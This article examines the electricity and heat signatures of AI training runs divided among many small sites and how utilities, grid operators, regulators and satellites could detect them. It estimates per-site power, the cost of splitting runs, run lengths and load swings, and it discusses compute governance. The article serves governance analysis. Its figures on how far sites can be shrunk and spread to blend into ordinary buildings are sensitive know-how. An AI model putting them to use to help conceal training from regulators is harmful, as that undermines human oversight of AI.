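# Power and heat signatures of AI training divided among many small sites

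## What a training run draws and who could notice it

The power and heat signature of an AI training run is the electricity its computers draw and the heat they give off, to the extent that someone outside the building can measure them. In training, a developer fits a model to data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Developers have usually kept those chips together in one purpose-built data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Five gigawatts would be enough to power New York City, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

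A developer can also divide the run among several sites, which train a single model together and exchange updates over a network. A site is one building or enclosure that holds part of the computing hardware. The divided run needs at least as much electricity in total as an undivided one, but each site uses only a share of it. With enough sites, that share falls to what a supermarket or a small factory uses. Whether anyone would notice such a site depends on who is looking, what instrument they use, and how much power the ordinary buildings around it draw.

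### Power, energy and FLOP

Power is the rate at which energy is used. An electric kettle draws two or three kilowatts but boils for only a few minutes, so it uses little energy. Three kilowatts for two minutes comes to a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the supply of around 80,000 households, or 1.25 kilowatts per household, averaged over day and night. At that rate, a one-megawatt site draws as much power as about 800 households.

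A developer can change the power of a run without changing its energy. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours. Stretched over 200 days, the same work draws 50 megawatts and uses the same energy. Split among ten equal sites over the original 100 days, it draws 10 megawatts at each site, and the total stays at 100 megawatts. Utilities bill largely for energy, but they size cables and transformers for power, and they notice a new customer mostly because of its power. A training site also has a higher load factor, the average draw divided by the peak, than a household. Its load factor is much closer to 1 because its computers train around the clock, while household use peaks in the evening and drops at night.

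Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For most language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the way forward through the model and about four on the way back, when the training program works out how to adjust it. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP by this rule. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same figure.

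A second Epoch AI article, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, estimates that ten gigawatts could support about 3.7 million GPUs of a recent type, with a combined theoretical speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. Real runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, and the article assumes 30%. At that rate, a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) of training would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4, which the article takes as the largest run up to then. Ten gigawatts divided evenly among the GPUs is about 2.7 kilowatts each, roughly the average power use of two households.

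Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world held about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware and that the largest single data centers held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. The unit does not directly measure power draw. A newer chip may count as several H100s while drawing much less power than that many H100s would, so an observer who knows only a building's power draw can misjudge its computing capacity by a wide margin.

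### Where the electricity goes

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. The building also uses electricity for fans, pumps and chillers, and loses some in its transformers and backup supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total electricity divided by its IT electricity. If the computers draw 1 megawatt and the PUE is 1.3, the utility delivers 1.3 megawatts. PUE cannot be below 1, and a PUE near 1 means that almost all the electricity reaches the computers.

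Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. A factory may store some of its energy in a product, for example by splitting a chemical, but a computer's circuits simply warm up as current flows through them. The only other energy to leave the building is a trace of light or radio in the communication lines. The cooling equipment adds to the total because its motors also turn electricity into heat. The 1.3 megawatts that enter by cable therefore leave as about 1.3 megawatts of heat. This release, called heat rejection, must happen at almost the same rate as the electricity arrives, or the chips would overheat within minutes. An observer could therefore estimate a site's power use from either its electricity or its heat, though heat spreads into air or water and is far harder to measure from a distance than current in a wire.

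### How distant sites share a run

In ordinary distributed training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, works through its own portion of the data and averages its adjustments with those of all the other groups after every step. Special cables make this quick inside a data center, but Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, would take 5,000 years over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site takes up to 500 steps on its own copy, then sends the accumulated change. The sites average their changes and all adopt the result before the next round begins. Exchanging once in 500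 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Developers often also shrink each message by sending only its largest entries and rounding them off, and ordinary network links are then fast enough.

This convenience takes extra electricity, because training across more sites requires more computation for the same quality. Epoch AI interprets the experiments as showing that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a single data center for the same result. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it with that many sites. With a handful of large sites, the loss in quality can be close to zero. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an average benchmark score of 64.1% for models trained with Google DeepMind's newest variant, against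 64.4% with the conventional method. The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centers can supply.

The largest run of this kind over the open internet appears to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and their March 2026 paper, *Covenant-72B*, calls the run the largest of its kind in both computation and model size. At six FLOP per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants could join and leave freely, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data-center equipment. They trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each message more than 146-fold.

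Other projects cut the model into consecutive slices, so that no participant has to hold all of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes one such model, Pluralis-8B, which was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Cruz's *Orion-100B* claims a larger model than Covenant's, which is true by parameter count, at 100 billion. But Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used only about 1/700 as many FLOP as Covenant's run. It ran on 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five data centers. The chips are rated at no more than 400 watts each, or under 20 kilowatts in total.

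Most observers would have missed these runs even if nobody had tried to hide them, because the runs were small in total. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. Runs near the frontier are the harder cases, and the companies that divide them use big sites. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between sites. Companies divide training for practical reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes clusters that need more electricity, cooling and floor space than any one building can provide, so a divided run is not in itself evidence that its owner wants to avoid notice.

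An older project shows how far the total and the share can drift apart. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. At a guess of 200 watts each, those cards drew 56 megawatts together, as much as a substantial data center, while a participating home added about as much as an evening of computer games. (Protein simulation needs far less exchange between machines than training does, so the example is about electricity and not about what volunteers could train.)

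### Who could notice

The local utility is the closest observer. It has a meter at every customer's connection, and interval meters record consumption every few minutes to an hour, accurately enough for billing. The readings give only the total for everything behind the connection, so the utility can tell from them that a customer draws 900 kilowatts day and night, but not whether computers, freezers or electric furnaces are responsible.

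Grid operators work further up the network, where they balance supply and demand across a region and monitor flows through high-voltage substations, often second by second. They can easily see the load of a customer large enough to have its own high-voltage connection, but they see smaller customers only as part of a combined load. One megawatt is 0.002% of the load in a region that uses 50 gigawatts. Even at a local substation that carries 30 megawatts, it may be less than the extra demand on a hot afternoon.

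Regulators mostly have documents that rules require from owners or utilities, such as permits for backup generators, applications for grid connections and annual energy reports. Unlike instrument readings, these records can show who owns a building and what it is for. But they omit facilities below the reporting threshold, the size at which reporting becomes mandatory, and they depend on people filling in the forms truthfully.

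Satellites and aircraft can observe a site without its operator's cooperation. Visible-light cameras record shapes such as roofs, rows of cooling units, transformers and building work, but they do not measure electricity use. Thermal cameras record the infrared that warm surfaces emit, which is more closely related to power use, but their images are less sharp. Thermal infrared has a wavelength around twenty times that of visible light, and the smallest detail that a lens or mirror of a given width can resolve grows in proportion to wavelength. Each pixel in a thermal image from orbit therefore covers a much wider area of ground. If a cooling unit of 10 square meters is 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings and lies in a pixel 100 meters wide, it raises the pixel's average temperature by about 0.02 degrees. Aircraft fly lower and get finer images, but they cover little ground in a day.

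### Measurable, reportable, distinguishable

People who call a site "detectable" may mean that its signal is measurable, that a rule requires someone to look for it, or that an observer who looks can tell the site from an ordinary building. A signal is measurable if it exceeds the detection limit, the smallest signal that an instrument or record can separate from noise. The evidence supports some of these claims and counts against others.

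A utility can easily measure the load of a one-megawatt site, which is hundreds of times larger than a meter needs to detect, and it bills the site every month. But staff at the utility may have no duty to ask what the electricity is for, and a clerk who did ask would find other customers with similar bills. These customers make up the background population, the ordinary buildings whose power use or appearance resembles that of the site. This difficulty hardly arises with a 300-megawatt campus, because very few buildings of any kind draw that much power.

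When training sites are hidden among many similar buildings, even a fairly accurate check can produce more false leads than true ones. In an invented example, 100 sites are hidden among 20,000 buildings of similar draw, so the base rate, the share of true targets among all the candidates, is 0.5%. A check that wrongly flags one ordinary building in a hundred would produce about 199 false leads and at most 100 true ones, and each lead would need a visit or some further record to settle it. Better meters would not help much, because the problem is the number of similar buildings rather than measurement error.

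### Why governance proposals count on visible facilities

Compute governance is the idea that states can oversee advanced AI through the hardware it needs. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to count, chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Kryś and colleagues call centralized training an attractive lever because the sites are easy to detect and belong to few owners. A government that knows where the large facilities are can ask who uses them, check a developer's declaration against their actual capacity and, in an emergency, order a shutdown. If it can't be confident that it knows about every facility that matters, it can't tell an honest declaration from an incomplete one. Epoch AI writes that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI rely on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier.

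Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the worry about divided runs is overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even counting all their locations, and governments could track the chips those companies buy, wherever they end up. According to the article, the separate data centers would still be too big to keep secret, and linking smaller ones would require fiber-optic construction, which is also easy to track.

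The argument about construction has weakened the most since the article appeared. At the time, the largest model it could cite for DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since been trained over commodity internet connections, without new fiber trenches. That run was a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, so it doesn't refute the claim, but it is no longer safe to assume that distributed training will require new fiber. The argument about ownership is much stronger because it doesn't depend on seeing buildings. A register of chip sales works equally well for one site or a hundred, provided that the sales are recorded. The strength of the claim about size depends on how many sites share the run, and the article doesn't give a number. Epoch AI doubts that internet projects will gather frontier amounts of computing capacity this decade, but still concludes that they limit which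 models regulation can reach if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers.

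## Calculating the power of each site

A site's average power draw depends on the total computation in the training run, the run's duration, the speed and power of the chips, and the number of sites. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the inputs is harder, especially the efficiency lost by dividing the run among sites.

### The formula and two examples

Dividing the training FLOP by the FLOP per second that one chip achieves in practice gives the run's size in chip-seconds, the time it would take on a single chip. Dividing that by the length of the run gives the number of chips. Multiplying by the power per chip and by the PUE gives the draw of the whole run, and dividing by the number of sites gives the draw of each. In one line:

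power per site = (k × C × p × PUE) ÷ (r × t × n)

Here C is the training FLOP, p the IT power per chip, r the FLOP per second that a chip achieves, t the length of the run in seconds and n the number of sites. The factor k accounts for the extra computation that a divided run needs to match the quality of an undivided one, and equals 1 if it needs none.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. If an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run of that size takes 9.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 3,000 years on one chip. To finish in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the developer needs about 12,200 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 18 megawatts. If the chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, each site has about 122 chips and draws about 180 kilowatts, roughly the average draw of 150 households.

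A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, needs about 161,000 chips and 240 megawatts for 90 days on the same assumptions. The table gives each site's power draw for both runs, with k set to 1.

| Run | Length | Total energy | 1 site | 10 sites | 100 sites | 500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 90 days | 40 million kWh | 18 MW | 1.8 MW | 180 kW | 37 kW |
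| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | 40 million kWh | 4.5 MW | 450 kW | 45 kW | 9 kW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 520 million kWh | 240 MW | 24 MW | 2.4 MW | 480 kW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 520 million kWh | 30 MW | 3 MW | 300 kW | 59 kW |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and some cells are less realistic than others. Nine kilowatts supplies six H100s, fewer than the eight in a standard server. Those six have 480 gigabytes of memory in total, but the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model need 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Such a site could take part only if the developer split the model into parts.

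Energy comparisons depend on whether they count all energy or only electricity. Ostrovsky writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That comparison apparently counts the town's fuel as well as its electricity. The 520 million kilowatt-hours used for training would supply about 49,000 homes with electricity for a year, at the article's average of 29 kilowatt-hours per household per day.

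### Checking the inputs

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that most developers have used for training. Real runs fall well short of this rated speed because chips wait for data and for one another. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the energy research institute EPRI prepared with Epoch AI, large runs usually reach 30–40% of the rated speed. The examples use 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is at the top of that range. At 30%, every power figure in the table would be about a third higher.

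The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip errs in the other direction. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, fans and network cards. EPRI gives about 1,500 watts per chip for large clusters and cites xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. At 1,500 watts per chip, a little less than half the power goes to the chips themselves, which agrees with what Ostrovsky reports for AI data centers in general.

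A server's power rating is the most it may draw. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured an eight-GPU H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model. It never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating. A follow-up with measurements from two facilities, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), also reported averages. The highest average for any workload was 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 974 watts per chip.

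Epoch AI assumes that network and storage equipment adds 10%, and EPRI gives a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centers. Together, these put the average draw at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts per chip. So 1.5 kilowatts is about right for sizing the electrical connection but a little high for the average draw. It may not be too high for a small site, because its cooling is likely to be less efficient than a large campus's. At a PUE of 1.55, which EPRI cites as the industry average for 2022, the average draw would be 1.7 kilowatts per chip.

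The two errors partly cancel. With measured power, a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 and utilization of 30–40%, the 90-day run in the first example draws between 14 and 23 megawatts, and the table's figure of 18 megawatts is near the middle of that range. Errors of this size hardly matter to an observer who wants to know whether a site uses about as much power as a supermarket or a steelworks.

The formula's results are also close to the figures for a real training run. EPRI reports that xAI trained Grok 3 with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps for around 120 days. With those values of C and t, the formula gives 96,000 chips and 145 megawatts, compared with a capacity of 150 megawatts at Colossus. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because EPRI uses the same cluster to support its figure of 1,500 watts per chip, and outside estimates of a run's FLOP are often calculated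 from the number of chips and the length of the run.

### The energy cost of dividing a run

The factor k is much less certain than any of these. It exceeds 1 because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them usually produces a somewhat worse model than training a single copy on all the data.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, provide the most systematic measurements. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in the conventional way and with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, at the same model size and number of tokens. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of conventional training for the smallest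 model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two copies, it went from 0.7% higher to slightly lower over the same range, and test runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed a prediction that DiLoCo would reach a lower loss than conventional training at those sizes.

A 1.1% gap in loss matters because loss falls slowly as computation grows. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the FLOP and lowered the loss by only 5.4%. At that rate, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model waste about a fifth of their computation, so k is about 1.26. For the 35-million-parameter model, k is roughly 2. DiLoCo on a single copy slightly outperforms conventional training. Relative to that single copy, using eight copies multiplies the computation the largest model needs by about 1.4, close to the 1.5 that Epoch AI derives from the paper.

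For 100 or 500 sites there is only Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, in which k grows by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in the number of sites. That amounts to k = n^0.195. Applied to the two 90-day runs, it gives:

| Sites | k | Energy, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Per site, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Per site, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 million kWh | 18 MW | 240 MW |
| 10 | 1.6 | 62 million kWh | 2.9 MW | 38 MW |
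| 100 | 2.5 | 97 million kWh | 450 kW | 5.9 MW |
| 500 | 3.4 | 133 million kWh | 120 kW | 1.6 MW |

Under this extrapolation, using ten times as many sites cuts each site's power draw by a factor of 6.4 rather than 10. At 100 sites, the developer of the smaller run would pay for 57 million extra kilowatt-hours, more than the undivided run uses in total. The developer would also need two and a half times as many chips, which cost far more than the electricity.

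The extrapolation could be too pessimistic because it ignores the model's size. Charles and colleagues found that the penalty shrinks as models grow, and a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally produce a model far larger than any they tested. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google DeepMind's newest variant even matched conventional training on a 5-billion-parameter model, using eight separate learners. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, extrapolates from similar experiments and estimates a larger loss than Epoch AI does for a run across about a hundred sites. So k is probably close to 1 for eight large sites, while any value from 1 to 4 is defensible for a hundred.

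An observer can't count on the extra energy, because a developer may accept a somewhat weaker model instead. The sites would then draw the power given in the first table.

Sites also lose time waiting for the network. In the INTELLECT-1 run, according to Epoch AI, the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 7, so the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Making up the lost time would take 18% more chips. This waiting lowers r, the speed a chip achieves, in the formula. It raises energy use less than k does because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one. Newer methods send updates while training continues, which avoids much of the wait.

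### Newer chips and larger runs

The examples use the H100 because measurements of it exist. Nvidia's next generation would need half as much power for the training run in the third row of the first table. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs with a theoretical speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in an 8-bit format. Epoch AI counts 196 kilowatts per rack, which is 132 for the rack itself plus 10% for other IT equipment, multiplied by a PUE of 1.35. At 30% utilization, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 595 racks and 117 megawatts, or 1.2 megawatts at each of 100 sites.

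Most of the power saving comes from training with 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the racks would run at half the speed and the total would be 233 megawatts, almost the same as in the table, partly because the new calculation assumes lower utilization and a higher PUE. EPRI estimates that the B200, the GPU in these racks, performs about 62% more operations per watt than the H100 in a like-for-like comparison. It also warns that 8-bit training may not deliver the full doubling of speed in practice, because coarser rounding can harm the model.

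Over several years, improvements in chips and algorithms change a site's signal as much as dividing the run does. EPRI finds that the efficiency of AI chips has improved by 26–40% a year, which halves the power of a run of fixed size every two to three years. Algorithms improve faster, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three a year, with a plausible range of two to six. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a fixed capability to about a quarter each year. A government that wants to detect any run above a given capability must therefore look for a smaller signal every year, even if each developer trains in a single building.

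The power drawn by frontier runs, by contrast, is growing. EPRI divides the growth in training computation, about fourfold a year, by the growth in run length (1.26) and in chip efficiency (1.4), and gets power growth of about 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI measures historical growth of 2.2 times a year and forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. At 2.2 times a year, dividing a frontier run among 100 sites offsets about six years of growth in power. Each site of a 10-gigawatt run would draw 100 megawatts, roughly as much as an entire frontier run drew in early 2025.

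### How long a run can last

Lengthening a run lowers the power of every site without any loss from averaging, but the runs whose length is public have been fairly short. EPRI lists 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 for Llama 3.1 405B and about 120 for Grok 3. The longest run on its list, Falcon-180B, took 180 days.

The reason is economic. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early leaves more time for training, while starting late means buying better chips. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time s and ends at the deadline D accumulates FLOP in proportion to

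e^(g × s) × (D − s).

Delaying the start raises the first factor at a proportional rate of g and lowers the second, the remaining time, at a proportional rate of 1/(D − s). The total is greatest when these rates are equal, so the best run length is D − s = 1/g. A developer who chooses a longer run gets a smaller total than a rival who starts later on better hardware and finishes on the same day.

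Counting only hardware progress, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years, based on the rate Sevilla and colleagues used of 0.281 a year, or a doubling every two and a half years. But a developer who waits also gets better algorithms and, in a growing industry, a larger budget, and these shorten the best length. The three rates add, so T = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending). The rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year contributes ln 3, or 1.10, rather than 2. The table below converts them into yearly factors.

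| Assumptions | Hardware per dollar | Algorithms | Spending | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from 2022 | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Recent rates | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Recent rates without spending | 1.35× | 3× | left out | 8.6 months |
| Heavy restriction of AI | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 740 days |

Rahman calculated the 4.5-month and 740-day figures. The 8.6-month figure is Epoch AI's own update, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It leaves out spending because a developer whose budget grows can add new chips during a run, so it gains nothing by waiting for the money. That assumption seems better for a large company. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues extended their derivation to a developer who adds hardware during a run but keeps the algorithms it started with. With their older growth rates, the best run length was 10.2 months.

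The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. EPRI expects growth to slow to 10–20% a year because companies want to release new models quickly. It estimates that 15% growth would bring runs to about 200 days by 2030.

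The model describes a soft limit, because running slightly longer than the best length loses little effective computation. By the same formula, at the growth rates behind the 8.6 months, a one-year run gets 94% of the effective computation of the best run that ends on the same day, and a two-year run gets 46%. Including growth in spending lowers these figures to 50% and 7%. So the one-year run in the first table is quite possible for a developer today. The two-year run would be a poor choice for anyone competing at the frontier, but a developer who wants one particular model and doesn't mind being overtaken could still choose it. Rental prices for chips fall over time, so Sevilla and colleagues expect a developer who rents to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips, which raises the power.

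Limits on AI training would favor longer runs, which draw less power at each site. Rahman's figure of 740 days assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending, values he chose after corresponding with the people who drafted a proposed international agreement to limit AI training. These rates are hypothetical, and the software rate matters most because it makes up four-fifths of the total. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because when progress is slow, old chips and methods stay competitive for longer and a slow run loses little. Going from 4.5 months to 740 days cuts the power draw of every site by a factor of 5.4 for the same FLOP. A treaty that gave governments a reason to look for hidden runs would therefore also make the setups with the faintest signatures in the first table more attractive to anyone who broke it, although a longer run gives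 observers more time to find the sites.

### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

The most detailed public design for a frontier training run divided among sites uses large ones. Epoch AI studied whether a company that couldn't get 10 gigawatts in one place could get it from several. It listed 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, that stand idle for much of the year, and imagined a data center near each. The plants' spare capacity ranges from 307 to 779 megawatts and totals just over 10 gigawatts, an average of about 435 megawatts per site. Even the smallest site would draw more power than the entire 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first table.

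The sites in this design exchange updates after every step instead of using low-communication training, so k stays at 1 and the developer has to pay for more cable capacity. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters that takes a training step about every five seconds, and allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber that link the sites. Sending the updates takes about 190 milliseconds, provided each link carries 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

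Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost about $410 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the computing racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 1% to the construction cost. In the worst case, where the chips sit idle during every exchange, a 100-day run takes five days longer. Dividing the run then increases its energy use by at most about 5%, compared with the factor of 1.8 that the naive extrapolation gives for 23 sites with low-communication training. A developer who pays for fiber therefore loses almost no computation, while one who uses ordinary links may lose a good deal. But fiber requires permits from several states and thousands of kilometers of trenches.

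Grid connections are the main reason to divide a run this way. Epoch AI reports that requests for connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts in different regions to building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. If data centers agreed to reduce their load for about 22 hours a year, the existing US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts, according to one estimate the study cites. These considerations favor sites of a few hundred megawatts, not a few hundred kilowatts. According to a note in the study, very small data centers would bring little benefit, except perhaps for concealment.

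Epoch AI expects companies to divide training runs only when they have to, even at hundreds of megawatts, because a single campus is simpler to run and copes better with future training methods that may need more communication. It predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt and, for runs above 10 gigawatts, networks of sites that each draw between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Practice so far fits that prediction. EPRI notes that Google has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, and that even the first phase of Colossus, at 150 megawatts, accounted for 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand.

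## Measurements of how a training load behaves over time

A training run draws nearly constant power from hour to hour, but its draw can fall by a third or more and recover within a second or so. A utility's meter records the hour-to-hour pattern, but training differs from other steady uses of electricity mostly in these rapid changes.

### Flat by the hour, uneven by the second

The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips working at or near rated power for days to months. In hourly data, such a run looks like a large, steady industrial load. The load from inference, which is answering users' requests with a finished model, varies with users' daily and weekly habits. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training peaked within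 about 3% of the power limit, while inference stayed about 21% below it.

The best-known faster trace is in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. It shows the power drawn by a production training job on racks of DGX-H100 servers, though the paper doesn't give the sampling rate. The chips drew close to their rated power while computing and close to idle power while exchanging their adjustments. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three per second. For a single H100, *EasyRider* (2026) reports that power falls by about 80% within milliseconds.

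Public data sets cover smaller groups of chips in more detail. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of each GPU every 100 milliseconds in 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further. Most of the runs used four L40S, A100, H100 or H200 chips. A typical trace has two level stretches while the software starts, then repeats the same pattern until the end: a short burst of high power on the forward pass, a longer and more uneven backward pass, and the update of the model. Larger models and batches raise the power only until the chips reach their maximum. Beyond that, extra work makes the run longer, which helps explain why the hourly readings are so flat. Vercellino and colleagues sampled at the same rate on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, about as many chips as a 100-kilowatt site would hold.

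The swings in power during training lower the load factor only modestly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a large run, based on published measurements, in which computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% for the rest. Measured every tenth of a second, the load factor of such a run, its average draw divided by its peak, is between 87% and 94%. Hourly meter readings would give a value very close to 100%. Over a whole year, the load factor depends mostly on what the site does between runs. A site that trains for 90 days and then stands idle has a yearly load factor of about 25%, however steady its draw was during training.

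Training also stops now and then. Developers periodically save the state of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a failure doesn't lose the whole run. In traces recorded by Wang and colleagues, computing largely pauses during a save and power falls to a level plateau just above idle. Choukse and colleagues list checkpoints, recovery from failures and the rebalancing of work among chips as further causes of dips, but they don't say how long the dips last, which matters because a slow meter can miss short ones.

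### Why grids worry about swings in step

In ordinary distributed training, all the chips wait for the data exchange after each step, so they pause together and the swing in power draw grows in proportion to the number of chips. If they paused at random moments, their pauses would mostly cancel out. Meta saw sudden power fluctuations of tens of megawatts across the data center when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

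Generators take time to respond to a change in demand. A grid also has natural frequencies, at which small, repeated changes in demand build up into large oscillations. According to Choukse and colleagues, distant parts of a grid sway against each other below 1 hertz, neighboring generators do so at about 1 to 2.5 hertz, and the shafts of large turbines twist at about 7 hertz and above. The strongest power swings in their trace fall in the two lower ranges. Repeated twisting at a shaft's natural frequency can eventually break it.

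The paper's comparison case is an unstable power plant in Florida. In January 2019, the plant set off grid oscillations that stopped only when it was taken offline. The disturbance came from a source of about 200 megawatts and caused no serious disruption, but the synchronized part of a large training run can be much bigger. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that recent monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz.

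Operators have responded by smoothing the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that removed the training pulses from the cluster's total draw by filling the pauses with other computation. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads a sudden change over 30 seconds or more. The absence of fast swings at a large campus is therefore not evidence that nobody is training there. Smoothing can also raise the average draw, which any meter records. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping each chip at or above 90% of its rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

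### What remains at one megawatt and at 100 kilowatts

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a small site draws about 1,500 watts in total per chip. If the chip's draw falls by 80% while everything else momentarily stays constant, the site's draw falls by 560 watts per chip, or 37%. This is close to the 30% in Kimpson and colleagues' model, so 35% is a reasonable round figure for the swing at a site without smoothing.

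| Site | H100s | Swing | Share of a 50-gigawatt region | Share of a 30-megawatt substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 200,000 | 105 MW | 0.2% | larger than the substation |
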